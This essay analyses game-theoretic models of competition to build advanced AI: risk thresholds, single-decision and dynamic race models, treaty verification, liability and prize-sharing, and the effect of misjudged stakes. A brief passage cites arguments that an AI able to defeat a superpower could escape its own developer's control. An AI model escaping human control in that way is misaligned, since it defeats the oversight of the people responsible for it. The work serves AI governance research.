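Regulators in other industries often limit how likely a given harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Jones's baseline risk of 1% over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British nuclear limit.

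A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between many separate deaths and one disaster that kills everybody. Jones's models have the same feature, and he notes that many people think extinction should count as worse. Regulators can allow for this by setting a lower permitted frequency for more severe accidents. Here are two invented sets of limits:

| Deaths in one accident | Proportional limit | Stricter limit |
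|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

Under the proportional limit, accidents that kill a hundred times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. This limit has the same shape as a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, so very large accidents could still contribute as many expected deaths as small ones. The stricter limit corresponds to an exponent of 2, and most of the expected deaths it allows come from small accidents.

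Neither limit is easy to apply to extinction. For 8 billion deaths, even the proportional limit would allow an annual probability of only 1 in 800 billion. No developer could show that its risk was that low, because the chance of an error in its safety argument would be far larger. A regulator would have to choose a higher limit for extinction and justify it separately.

### Risk thresholds for AI developers

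Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safety measures. When they wrote in June 2024, AI companies were defining capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on the risk they would accept. Anthropic, for instance, matched specific abilities to specific safety measures. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities, safeguards or other factors as well as by estimates of risk.

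Companies have revised their frameworks since then. In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk itself to be very low. A judgement in words is hard to compare with a nuclear limit or another company's judgement, because "very low" could mean 1 in 1,000 to one company and 1 in a million to another.

Developers find a model's abilities easier to test than the risk it adds. Suppose a company decides that releasing a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If 50 groups might attempt such an attack each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 5 million. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers could not detect so small a change. But the company can test whether the model helps beginners with a difficult laboratory step, and require stronger safeguards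 if it does.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But a company under competitive pressure could still produce a low estimate to stay within its limit. Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, partly because someone has to weigh the harms against the benefits and the cost of safety measures.

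A limit on each developer's risk also does not limit the industry's total risk. If ten developers each run an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, the total is about 1% a year, and it rises with each additional developer. To keep the total at 0.1%, each of the ten would have to stay near 0.01%. Developers that set thresholds separately have no reason to lower them to allow for one another's risks, so a limit on the total would require an agreement or a regulator to divide it among them.

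## When restraint pays in a single decision

A limit on the industry's total risk would require an agreement, and states will keep one only if holding back is worth more to them than a better chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before it is. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. (A race that unfolds over time can turn out differently.)

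### The chance of winning and the thresholds

If two equally capable states make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^(*r*/σ), where *e* is about 2.718, *r* is the probability that a state loses control of its AI if it races and wins, and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. With a 15% risk and a σ of 0.1, racing raises the odds from even to *e*^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, which is an 82% chance of winning. A state that pauses and still wins has no risk of losing control of its AI.

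Suppose the winner takes all (W = 1). State A then gets 1 from a safe win, 0 from a safe loss and −C from a catastrophe.

| A's choice | B's choice | A wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Pause | Race | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 15% |

If B pauses, racing raises A's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points but creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Racing is better for A only if C is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6. If B races, A gains 24 points by racing too and adds less than 3 points to the risk. Racing is then better for A unless C is above about 8.9.

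For two equal states, the equilibria depend on C. When C is below about 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it is a trust game, in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Above 8.9, each state does better by pausing whatever the other does, so mutual pausing is the only equilibrium.

The appendix to the paper gives the thresholds for other values. A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

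C > *W*ℓ(1 − *e*^(−*r*/σ))/*r* − 1,

and a state whose rival races should pause if

C > (1 − *r*)*W*ℓ(*e*^(*r*/σ) − 1)/*r* − 1,

where ℓ is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice.

### How confident a state must be in its rival

Take C = 4, in the middle of the trust game. If A races and B pauses, A expects 0.695 − 4 × 0.123, or about 0.20. The other payoffs follow in the same way, with A's listed first:

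| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| A races | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.175, −0.175 |

Pausing makes A better off by about 0.30 if B pauses and worse off by about 0.13 if B races. If *p* is the probability that B pauses, A should pause when 0.30*p* is greater than 0.13(1 − *p*). Using unrounded payoffs, this requires *p* to be above 31%. The same calculation for other harm ratios gives:

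| C | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 8 | 3% |

The term "trust game" therefore covers very different situations. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it puts the odds that its rival will also pause at almost 4 to 1 or higher, and an agreement without good inspections would probably fail. At C = 8, a state should pause even if it is nearly certain that its rival will race.

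In the model, a state compares the payoffs of racing and pausing, and either can be the better choice when both payoffs are positive or both are negative. At C = 2, racing against a pausing rival has a payoff of 0.45, but pausing has a payoff of 0.50, so a mutual pause is stable. At C = 4, a mutual race gives each state a payoff of −0.175, yet neither would gain by stopping alone. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is therefore not quite accurate when it explains that a moratorium becomes stable because the expected payoff of racing turns negative.

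### When one state is ahead

A lead changes the thresholds because the leader and the follower have different amounts to gain by racing. These are the results for three sizes of lead, with the other values unchanged:

| Lead | Both race | Trust game | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
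| 0.2 | C below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. If only the follower races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The leader is still more likely to win, and racing too would raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6% to 15%. At C = 2, the leader does better by pausing (an expected payoff of 0.51, against 0.45 for racing), while the follower does better by racing (0.21, against 0.12 for pausing). Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for this outcome, in which the follower races and the leader pauses.

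Once C passes 3.6, the follower pauses too. Neither state needs to trust the other, because the leader would pause whatever the follower does, and the follower knows it. Two equal states with a C of 4 would need some confidence in each other to pause. A clear lead can therefore make a mutual pause easier to reach, provided both states know how large the lead is.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas only partly support their claim that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the states are equal. Equal states can remain stuck in a race at values of C up to 8.9, higher than for any other pair. But the range of C over which racing is the *only* equilibrium is widest, extending to about 3.1, when the leader is ahead by about 0.13.

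### What moves the thresholds

The thresholds for equal states vary widely with the model's assumptions. The first three rows below use values from the paper, and the last three change the level of danger.

| Assumptions | Trust game begins at C of | Pausing is the only equilibrium above C of |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 30% risk, with the extra speed the model implies | 0.6 | 21.3 |
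| 30% risk, with no extra speed | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Pausing leaves a 5% risk, same speed | 2.7 | 13.8 |

Lowering the winner's advantage helps because defeat becomes easier to accept. Doubling σ helps even more. In practice, σ measures how much luck decides the contest, and a state gains less by cutting corners when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of their two states always wins, so the calculation leaves out the chance that nobody succeeds.

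The two rows with a 30% risk show a more serious difficulty, which is that the formulas use the same number, *r*, for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. Roussel and colleagues assume that safety work reduces capability, so a state that skips more of it runs a greater risk and also moves faster. If the risk from racing is 30%, a racing state beats an equally capable pausing rival 95% of the time instead of 82%, so pausing alone makes sense only if C exceeds 21. If the extra danger brings no extra speed, a C of about 3 is enough.

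Which of these is closer to the truth depends on where the danger comes from. A developer that skips a six-month safety test accepts more risk and saves six months, but a discovery that superintelligence is harder to control than previously thought makes racing more dangerous without making it faster. Anyone using the model to predict how states would react to bad news about AI needs to separate the two effects.

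The last row assumes that a state that pauses and wins still runs a 5% risk. Racing then adds less risk, so C must be larger to justify holding back.

The paper also leaves out some choices that real states have. A state could keep developing AI while spending more on safety, which Roussel and colleagues expect would be the best option in a narrow range of circumstances. A defeated state could also still build its own superintelligence, whereas in the model the race ends with the first success. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a stable moratorium less likely.

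Nobody has measured C for a government. The values implied by Jones's acceptable risks, about 2.4 to 19, are only a rough guide. At 2.4 an equal state would need 64% confidence in its rival, and at 19 it would need none. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perceived C is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It shows growing concern, but people may be more concerned because they think a catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven accepts that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the potential benefits of racing outweigh the downsides.

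### When holding back alone achieves nothing

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a different conclusion about what a state should do when its rival races. In their model for RAND, two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less work on reducing risk. The country that builds artificial general intelligence first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If one country keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates, it builds it first with probability *x*, less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, whichever builds it first.

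A country that accelerates therefore raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), whatever its rival does. If that gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the title, and if it is smaller, the game is a trust game. A mutual race is an equilibrium however large *c* is, because once the rival has accelerated, both countries will incur *c* anyway. A country that stays careful would then reduce its chance of coming first without becoming any safer.

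This is the main difference from the model of Roussel and colleagues, where the danger depends on who wins. A pausing state sometimes beats a racing one, and the world is then safe. That small effect is the only reason a state with a C above 8.9 should pause against a rival that races.

The same reasoning gives the confidence a country needs in the RAND model. Accelerating always brings the gain, but it adds *c* only if the rival would otherwise have kept to the baseline. So restraint is worthwhile if the probability that the rival holds back is greater than the gain divided by *c*. With the same winner-takes-all prize and 18% chance for the slower country, the gain is 0.32. If *c* is 15% of C, then *c* is 0.6 at C = 4, and a country needs to be 53% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 31%.

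The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes restraint even less attractive, because it values a mutual pause at 0 rather than as an even chance of a safe victory. Building alone is worth the risk if the probability of catastrophe is below 1/(1 + C), where C is how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. If C is 9, the game becomes a trust game once the risk exceeds 10%. At a 15% risk, it is a trust game only if C is above about 5.7.

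| Model, with a 15% risk | Confidence needed at C = 4 | At C = 8 | Can pausing be best against a racer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | 31% | 3% | Yes, if C is above 8.9 |
| Abraham and colleagues | 53% | 26% | No |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Race even if certain | 71% | No |

The bottom row uses the post's assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good, and also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first determines the outcome for everyone. The post's author notes in a reply to a comment that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing could be the only equilibrium over a range of risks. A second racer would then add to the danger, so one side could reduce it by holding back alone.

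### Keeping a treaty that inspectors can check

The models so far compare a racer with a rival that keeps pausing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a rival that finds out about the racing and responds. Their report is about tamper-resistant devices inside AI chips that could prove how the chips have been used or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they analyze when two powers that have agreed to such a system would keep to it.

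Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth *U*. If one side cheats and the other discovers it, both race without restrictions, with a probability *d* of catastrophe. The first to cheat wins the race with probability *w*. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%. Cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above about 74%. If inspectors would catch cheating almost at once, two equal powers would each have about a 50% chance of winning, so the treaty would hold.

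Because defeat is as bad as catastrophe here, this is equivalent to a winner-takes-all race with a C of 0. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, equal states with a C of 0 always race. The treaty can survive here because it is worth two thirds of a victory instead of half, and because a cheater doesn't get to race against a rival that stands still. If the treaty were worth only half a victory and the risk were 15%, it would hold only if the cheater's chance of winning were below 59%. A state racing against a rival that pauses permanently has an 82% chance, so the treaty would depend on fast detection.

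Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that this preference makes cheating more tempting. They also mistakenly write that if *d* is above 1/*U*, the treaty is stable whatever the cheater's chance of winning. The threshold that follows from their inequality is 1 − 1/*U*, which is 33% at *U* = 1.5 and 67% at *U* = 3. Their version gives 67% and 33% instead, so for large prizes it makes treaties look more stable than they are.

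The same inequality shows whether a leader would sign in the first place. With the example values, a state with an 80% chance of winning would refuse, since racing is worth 1.08 to it and the treaty is worth 1. It would sign if it thought the risk was above about 17%, or if the follower offered concessions that made the treaty worth 8% more.

### When states put survival first

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game without estimating a threshold. They address people who favour racing because they expect AI to give a decisive military advantage and think states put survival first. They argue that a rival might attack to prevent that advantage, and that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its own developer if it escaped control. A small group that controlled the AI could also use it to overthrow their own government. Persuading someone who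 expects a smaller military advantage would require a different argument.

Two illustrations in their paper imply very different levels of trust. In one, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, which the United States considers just as bad, so the United States builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build. If it thought Chinese dominance was half as bad as extinction, and dominance was the only danger from a Chinese project, 80% confidence would be enough.

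The other illustration is a payoff table for a trust game. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These values assume that the table lists the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, the table makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1/9, or about 11%. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the low threshold fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could make cooperation possible even if it is far from perfect.

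As the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, a state often needs less confidence that its rival will hold back, but not always. If a mutual race and restraint alone both became 5 points worse, the gap would grow from 9 to 14, but the state would still need 11% confidence. A more dangerous race lowers the confidence needed only if it also increases what the state loses by racing against a restrained rival, or reduces what it loses by holding back alone.

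## When a larger danger restrains a race, and when it does not

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states each make one decision, and both pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough. Real developers decide repeatedly and can react to each other. Two recent models that include timing seem to disagree about whether a larger danger restrains a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough danger rules out an endless race. In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone.

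### Racing and pacing over time

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research makes AI safe up to some level of capability, called the safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Firms that advance along the threshold at speed *g*, which is called pacing, run no risk.

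A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate β. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half, and the hazard rate does not depend on how far the leader is above the threshold. The units are arbitrary, but a firm that raced for one unit of time against a stationary rival would multiply its profit by about seven.

Each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both firms race, and at half that rate if both pace. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate. The hazard reduces expected profit as an equal cut in the growth rate would, so both firms prefer the race when the hazard is below 0.5.

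A leader that paces while its rival races gives up more. Its progress falls from 1 to one half, which lowers its profit growth by 1, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is above 1. In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

The table shows the value of future profits as a multiple of current profit, at a discount rate of 3. The fourth column is for a leader so far ahead that its rival will not catch up for a very long time.

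| Hazard rate | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | Which pattern is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.33 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 | Pacing only |

These results assume that firms respond only to their current positions. If they can also threaten to race forever after any breach, the lower cutoff stays the same, because pacing is still sustainable only if both firms prefer it to a mutual race.

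A larger danger can lead to a safer outcome. At a hazard of 0.3, the chance of disaster is about 26% in one unit of time and 95% after ten. The firms accept this risk to everyone else because they discount the future and would lose only their own profits. At a hazard of 1.5, if two firms start on the threshold and pace, they never have a disaster.

Faster safety research also favours pacing, since firms then give up less growth by staying safe. If *g* rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

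Pacing is harder to start if AI is already ahead of safety, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that tied firms facing a hazard of 0.9 will wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 units of capability above the threshold; otherwise they race forever. The limit rises to 0.17 at a hazard of 5 but falls to 0.11 at a hazard of 20, because firms facing extreme danger would probably not survive the wait and so have less reason to begin it.

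### Why one firm's slowdown can fail

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the equivalent of a 0.9 hazard. The leader is on the safety threshold, and the follower is 0.1 units behind. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower also paces from then on, the leader's payoff is about 0.370. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have received by racing from the start.

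The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the follower will pace after catching up. This threshold is low, but a leader that expects its rival to race whatever happens will still not slow down.

A firm that is ahead gives up more by slowing down. With the same numbers, tied firms can pace at any hazard above 0.5, but a leader that is 0.1 ahead will let its rival catch up only if the hazard is above 0.70, and a leader that is 0.5 ahead only if it is above 0.97. In the single-decision model, by contrast, a clear lead could make a mutual pause easier.

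If one of two tied firms slows down, the other becomes the leader, and its system will still be above the threshold unless it slows too. When the hazard is above 1, a leader does better by pacing even if its rival races, so the firm that slows first can rely on the other's self-interest. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the first firm has to rely on the other's willingness to cooperate.

### Finding out too late

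Companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a fixed delay passes before a model becomes visible to the rival and starts to produce profit and risk. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that it keeps even if its rival then races too.

The longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium depends on the hazard. The table below uses the same numbers as before, and its last column assumes one unit of time is two years.

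| Hazard rate | Longest lag | In months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 15 |

Companies can sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is 1 or above, but at no lag if it is below 0.5. Between those values, pacing requires a short enough lag, so a moderately dangerous technology needs the closest monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models. Evaluators would not guarantee restraint, though, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

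The companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that can stop development but never restart. Only further development creates risk, so the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a certain ceiling, which is about 3.5 units of technology in one example. Doubling the hazard at every level of technology lowers the ceiling to 1.7, and quadrupling the hazard lowers it to zero.

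If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there can also be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would lose ground while its rival, unaware, kept increasing the risk to both. Faster detection usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm suspects the other may be a type that never stops, somewhat better detection can tempt both to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping themselves.

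### A loss that cancels out

Tan starts at a later stage, when two players are already racing and one is about to deploy. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer the same loss if it isn't. The chance that it is safe depends on how long safety research has gone on.

In the earlier example, there was a 90% chance that the AI was safe, deployment cost 1, and a catastrophe would cost each player 10. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 100 changes what is worthwhile but not what the player does:

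| Cost of catastrophe to each player | A racing player deploys above | The deployer expects to gain above | Both players together gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

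The size of the catastrophe does not affect a player's choice because a player that waits expects its rival to deploy an equally risky system. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike can expect peace to continue, so it has a stronger reason to wait when war would be more destructive.

The result changes if a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan calls the extra motive to deploy first a "saviour premium". Suppose a player thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 85%. If the harm from a catastrophe is 10, the player deploys for a prize above 0.6 instead of 1.1. If the harm is 20, it would deploy even an AI with no commercial value in order to deploy before its rival. In this case, a greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as expressing this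 belief about their own companies, though they can't all be right that theirs is the safest.

Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a disaster that falls short of ending civilisation, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. People might conclude that a catastrophe could be worse than they had thought, but that harm cancels out. With a saviour premium, the warning could even speed up the race.

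This argument covers only what people would learn about the size of the harm. A disaster would probably also make them think failure was more likely, and a failed AI brings no prize. In Tan's formula, if the chance of safety falls from 90% to 50%, the deployment threshold rises from 1.1 to 2. That restraint is modest, but it requires no new rules.

### Liability and sharing the prize

Tan's remedies change the payoffs to make going first less attractive. One is a liability that only the deployer pays, so it does not cancel out. Tan calculates that a liability of twice each player's loss from catastrophe, or 20 in the example, would raise the deployment threshold to 3.3, the level that is best for both players together. A liability of 10 would raise it to 2.2, where the prize just covers the cost of deployment and the player's own expected loss from a catastrophe, but not the liability.

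Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so the deployer would pay a deposit in advance. It would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. But in Tan's formula, the deployer pays the liability only if the AI proves unsafe, which has a 10% chance in the example, so if forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 2 would have the same effect as a liability of 20. A deposit based on the true cost of global ruin would still be unaffordable, as Tan accepts for his own figure, so he sees liability as most useful against severe disasters that people would survive. Even a smaller deposit would raise the threshold.

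Sharing the prize works because players lose less by coming second. In the example, guaranteeing the second player a third of the prize would raise the deployment threshold to 3.3. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100, the second player would need about 48% of the prize. If the prize were split equally, nobody would gain by being first.

Tan wants to combine prize-sharing with inspections. If inspections show that a rival is far from being able to deploy, a player can take its time, but if they show that the rival is about to deploy, the player may rush out an unsafe system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, early information protects an agreement because there is still time to respond before a breach becomes decisive. Together, the two results suggest that inspections are more useful early in a race than at the end.

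### The condition that divides the models

Each model asks whether a developer gains more from a better chance of winning than it loses by adding to the risk. On the scale used earlier, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. Given what its rival does, a developer should race if

*W* × (increase in its chance of a safe win) > (*C* + 1 − *W*) × (its own effect on risk).

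In a winner-takes-all race, *W* is 1, so the right-hand side is *C* times the developer's own effect. With a 15% risk and a racing rival, a state in the single-decision model gained 24 percentage points by racing and added 2.7 points to the risk, so racing was worthwhile up to a *C* of 8.9. If it had added only 0.1 points, *C* would have had to exceed about 240 to justify holding back, and if it had added nothing, no value of *C* would have been high enough. If racing lowers the risk, a larger *C* becomes a reason to race, which is the saviour premium.

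In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader paces on the threshold, which removes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. A follower has no effect on the hazard until it catches up, so it races however high the hazard is, as Tan's players do. The two models therefore agree about developers in the same position.

Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely a disaster is, while Tan varies how bad it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm's loss from a disaster is always its future profits. They point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

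Even when everyone would share the loss from a disaster, a developer can still affect the risk of one. Bova and colleagues note that in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a disaster also leaves every team with nothing. But the risk in that model depends on how careful the winner was. In the earlier two-team results, raising *C* from 1 to 9 in a winner-takes-all race lowers the risk from 42% to 10%.

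Tan gets an own effect of zero by assuming that the rival would deploy an equally risky system immediately. This is a strong assumption, because his model also says that more time for safety research makes AI safer. Suppose the risk is 10% now and halves every year, and the rival would deploy only after a delay. Holding back then reduces the risk, and the size of the catastrophe matters again:

| Rival's delay | Own effect on risk | Deployment threshold if catastrophe costs 10 | If it costs 100 |
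|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 month | 0.6 points | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 2.9 points | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 12 months | 5 points | 1.7 | 6.7 |

The calculation leaves out the chance that the player could still deploy first later on, which would be a further reason to wait.

Tan's claim that a larger catastrophe does not deter developers holds only in the top row. His claim that it widens the range of harmful deployment holds more widely, whenever a developer's own effect is positive but smaller than the total risk. With a 12-month delay, for example, the deployer would still expect to lose if the prize were worth between 1.7 and 2.2 at the lower cost, or between 6.7 and 12.2 at the higher one.

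Gan's model of three companies lies between the extremes. Each company's speed determines a third of the industry's hazard. If each company had to act as if its own speed determined the whole hazard, the risk from a race would fall from 75% to 33%. If a company's speed no longer affected its chance of winning the commercial prize, the risk would fall to 12%.

A greater danger can also make Gan's companies go faster. If safety research becomes a quarter less productive, the risk at the original speed rises from 75% to 86%. The companies then use 95% of their computing power to make AI more capable, up from 50% and the most the model allows, and the risk reaches 89%. They speed up because a month's delay no longer removes enough risk to justify falling behind. Bad news about AI should encourage restraint only if holding back would still make the technology safer.

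### What evidence would help

Analysts could start by measuring how far apart developers are, using the dates on which rivals reached the same results on tests of dangerous abilities. A gap of a few days would support Tan's assumption that someone else would soon create the same risk. A gap of a year would give the leader much more influence, provided that safety researchers used the time well. Testing similarly capable systems released a year apart would show whether their safeguards had improved.

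Analysts could use incident records to check whether the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. If trailing companies' systems also cause serious incidents, those companies can reduce the risk by holding back even while behind. Analysts should allow for how widely each system is used, since a less advanced system could have more incidents simply because more people use it.

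How rivals respond to a slowdown is the hardest thing to measure. If one company pauses, evaluators with access to its competitors could check whether they change how much computing power they devote to new models. Public release dates would be a poor substitute, because a competitor might release a model it had finished months earlier. A competitor might also slow down for an unrelated reason, such as a chip shortage, so a single pause would be weak evidence of how rivals respond.

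Independent comparisons of safety would help to test the saviour premium. If the leading companies' safeguards are about equally good, none of them can justify racing by claiming that its victory would be safer. If one company is clearly safer, it may be right that slowing down would increase the danger, and an agreement that slowed only that company could do harm.

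## What happens when the stakes are misjudged

So far, the developers in the models have known how bad a catastrophe would be and how much they would gain by winning, but real developers have to guess. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm ratio (C) as known and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. Their formulas still work when states are mistaken, as long as each state's actions are calculated from its beliefs and the results of those actions from the true values.

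### Misjudging the harm

In this example, two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner has raced. The true C is 4. States that know this are in a trust game, and each should pause if it is at least 31% confident that the other will. The table shows what happens when one or both states are wrong about C. In the last two rows, the state with the correct estimate also knows the other's estimate.

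| A believes C is | B believes C is | Result | Chance of catastrophe | True payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both race | 15% | −0.175, −0.175 |
| 10 | 10 | Both pause | 0% | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | A pauses, B races | 12.3% | −0.31, 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | Both race | 15% | −0.175, −0.175 |
| 10 | 4 | Both pause | 0% | 0.50, 0.50 |

In the third row, B wins about 82% of the time, and A's caution barely reduces the danger. B thinks racing has raised its payoff from 0.50 to 0.57, but racing has actually lowered it to 0.20. The mistake hurts A even more, because A would have got 0.50 if B had paused too.

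Correcting only the estimate of A, the cautious state, raises the risk from 12.3% to 15%. Once A learns that C is 4, it no longer thinks pausing is worthwhile against a rival that is sure to race, so it races too. Correcting only B's estimate removes the danger, because B can count on A to pause and now prefers to pause too. If a campaign to inform governments can reach only one of them, it should choose the one that underestimates the harm.

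Smaller errors can matter too, because they change how much confidence a state needs in its rival before it will pause. A state that is 50% confident in its rival will pause if it believes C is 3 or 4, but race if it believes C is 2.

Misjudging the probability has a similar effect. Suppose both states know that C is 4 and are right about how much speed racing brings, but think it carries a 5% risk instead of 15%. They would then think mutual restraint worthwhile only if C were above about 6.8, so both would race.

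### Misjudging the prize

One way a state can overrate the prize is by exaggerating how good a safe win would be. This lowers its estimate of C, the harm divided by the value of winning. If winning is worth a quarter of what the state imagines, the state mistakes a true C of 4 for a C of 1, and races.

States can also exaggerate how much worse losing is than winning (the winner's advantage, W). Suppose the loser would keep half the value of a safe win, so W is 0.5, but both states believe the winner takes all. This error raises the lowest C at which mutual restraint can hold from about 0.3 to 1.6, so at a true C of 1 it turns a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. It also raises the C above which a state should pause even if its rival races, from about 3.9 to 8.9. At a C of 4, just above the correct threshold, two states that judged W correctly would both pause without needing to trust each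 other, but two that overrate it would need 31% confidence in each other.

Exaggerating the harm and the prize by the same factor does not change how racing compares with pausing. A government that values a safe win at $10 trillion and a catastrophe as a $40 trillion loss has a C of 4. If it multiplies both figures by ten, C is still 4. Describing AI as both far more wonderful and far more dangerous than it is may therefore not change a rival's choice.

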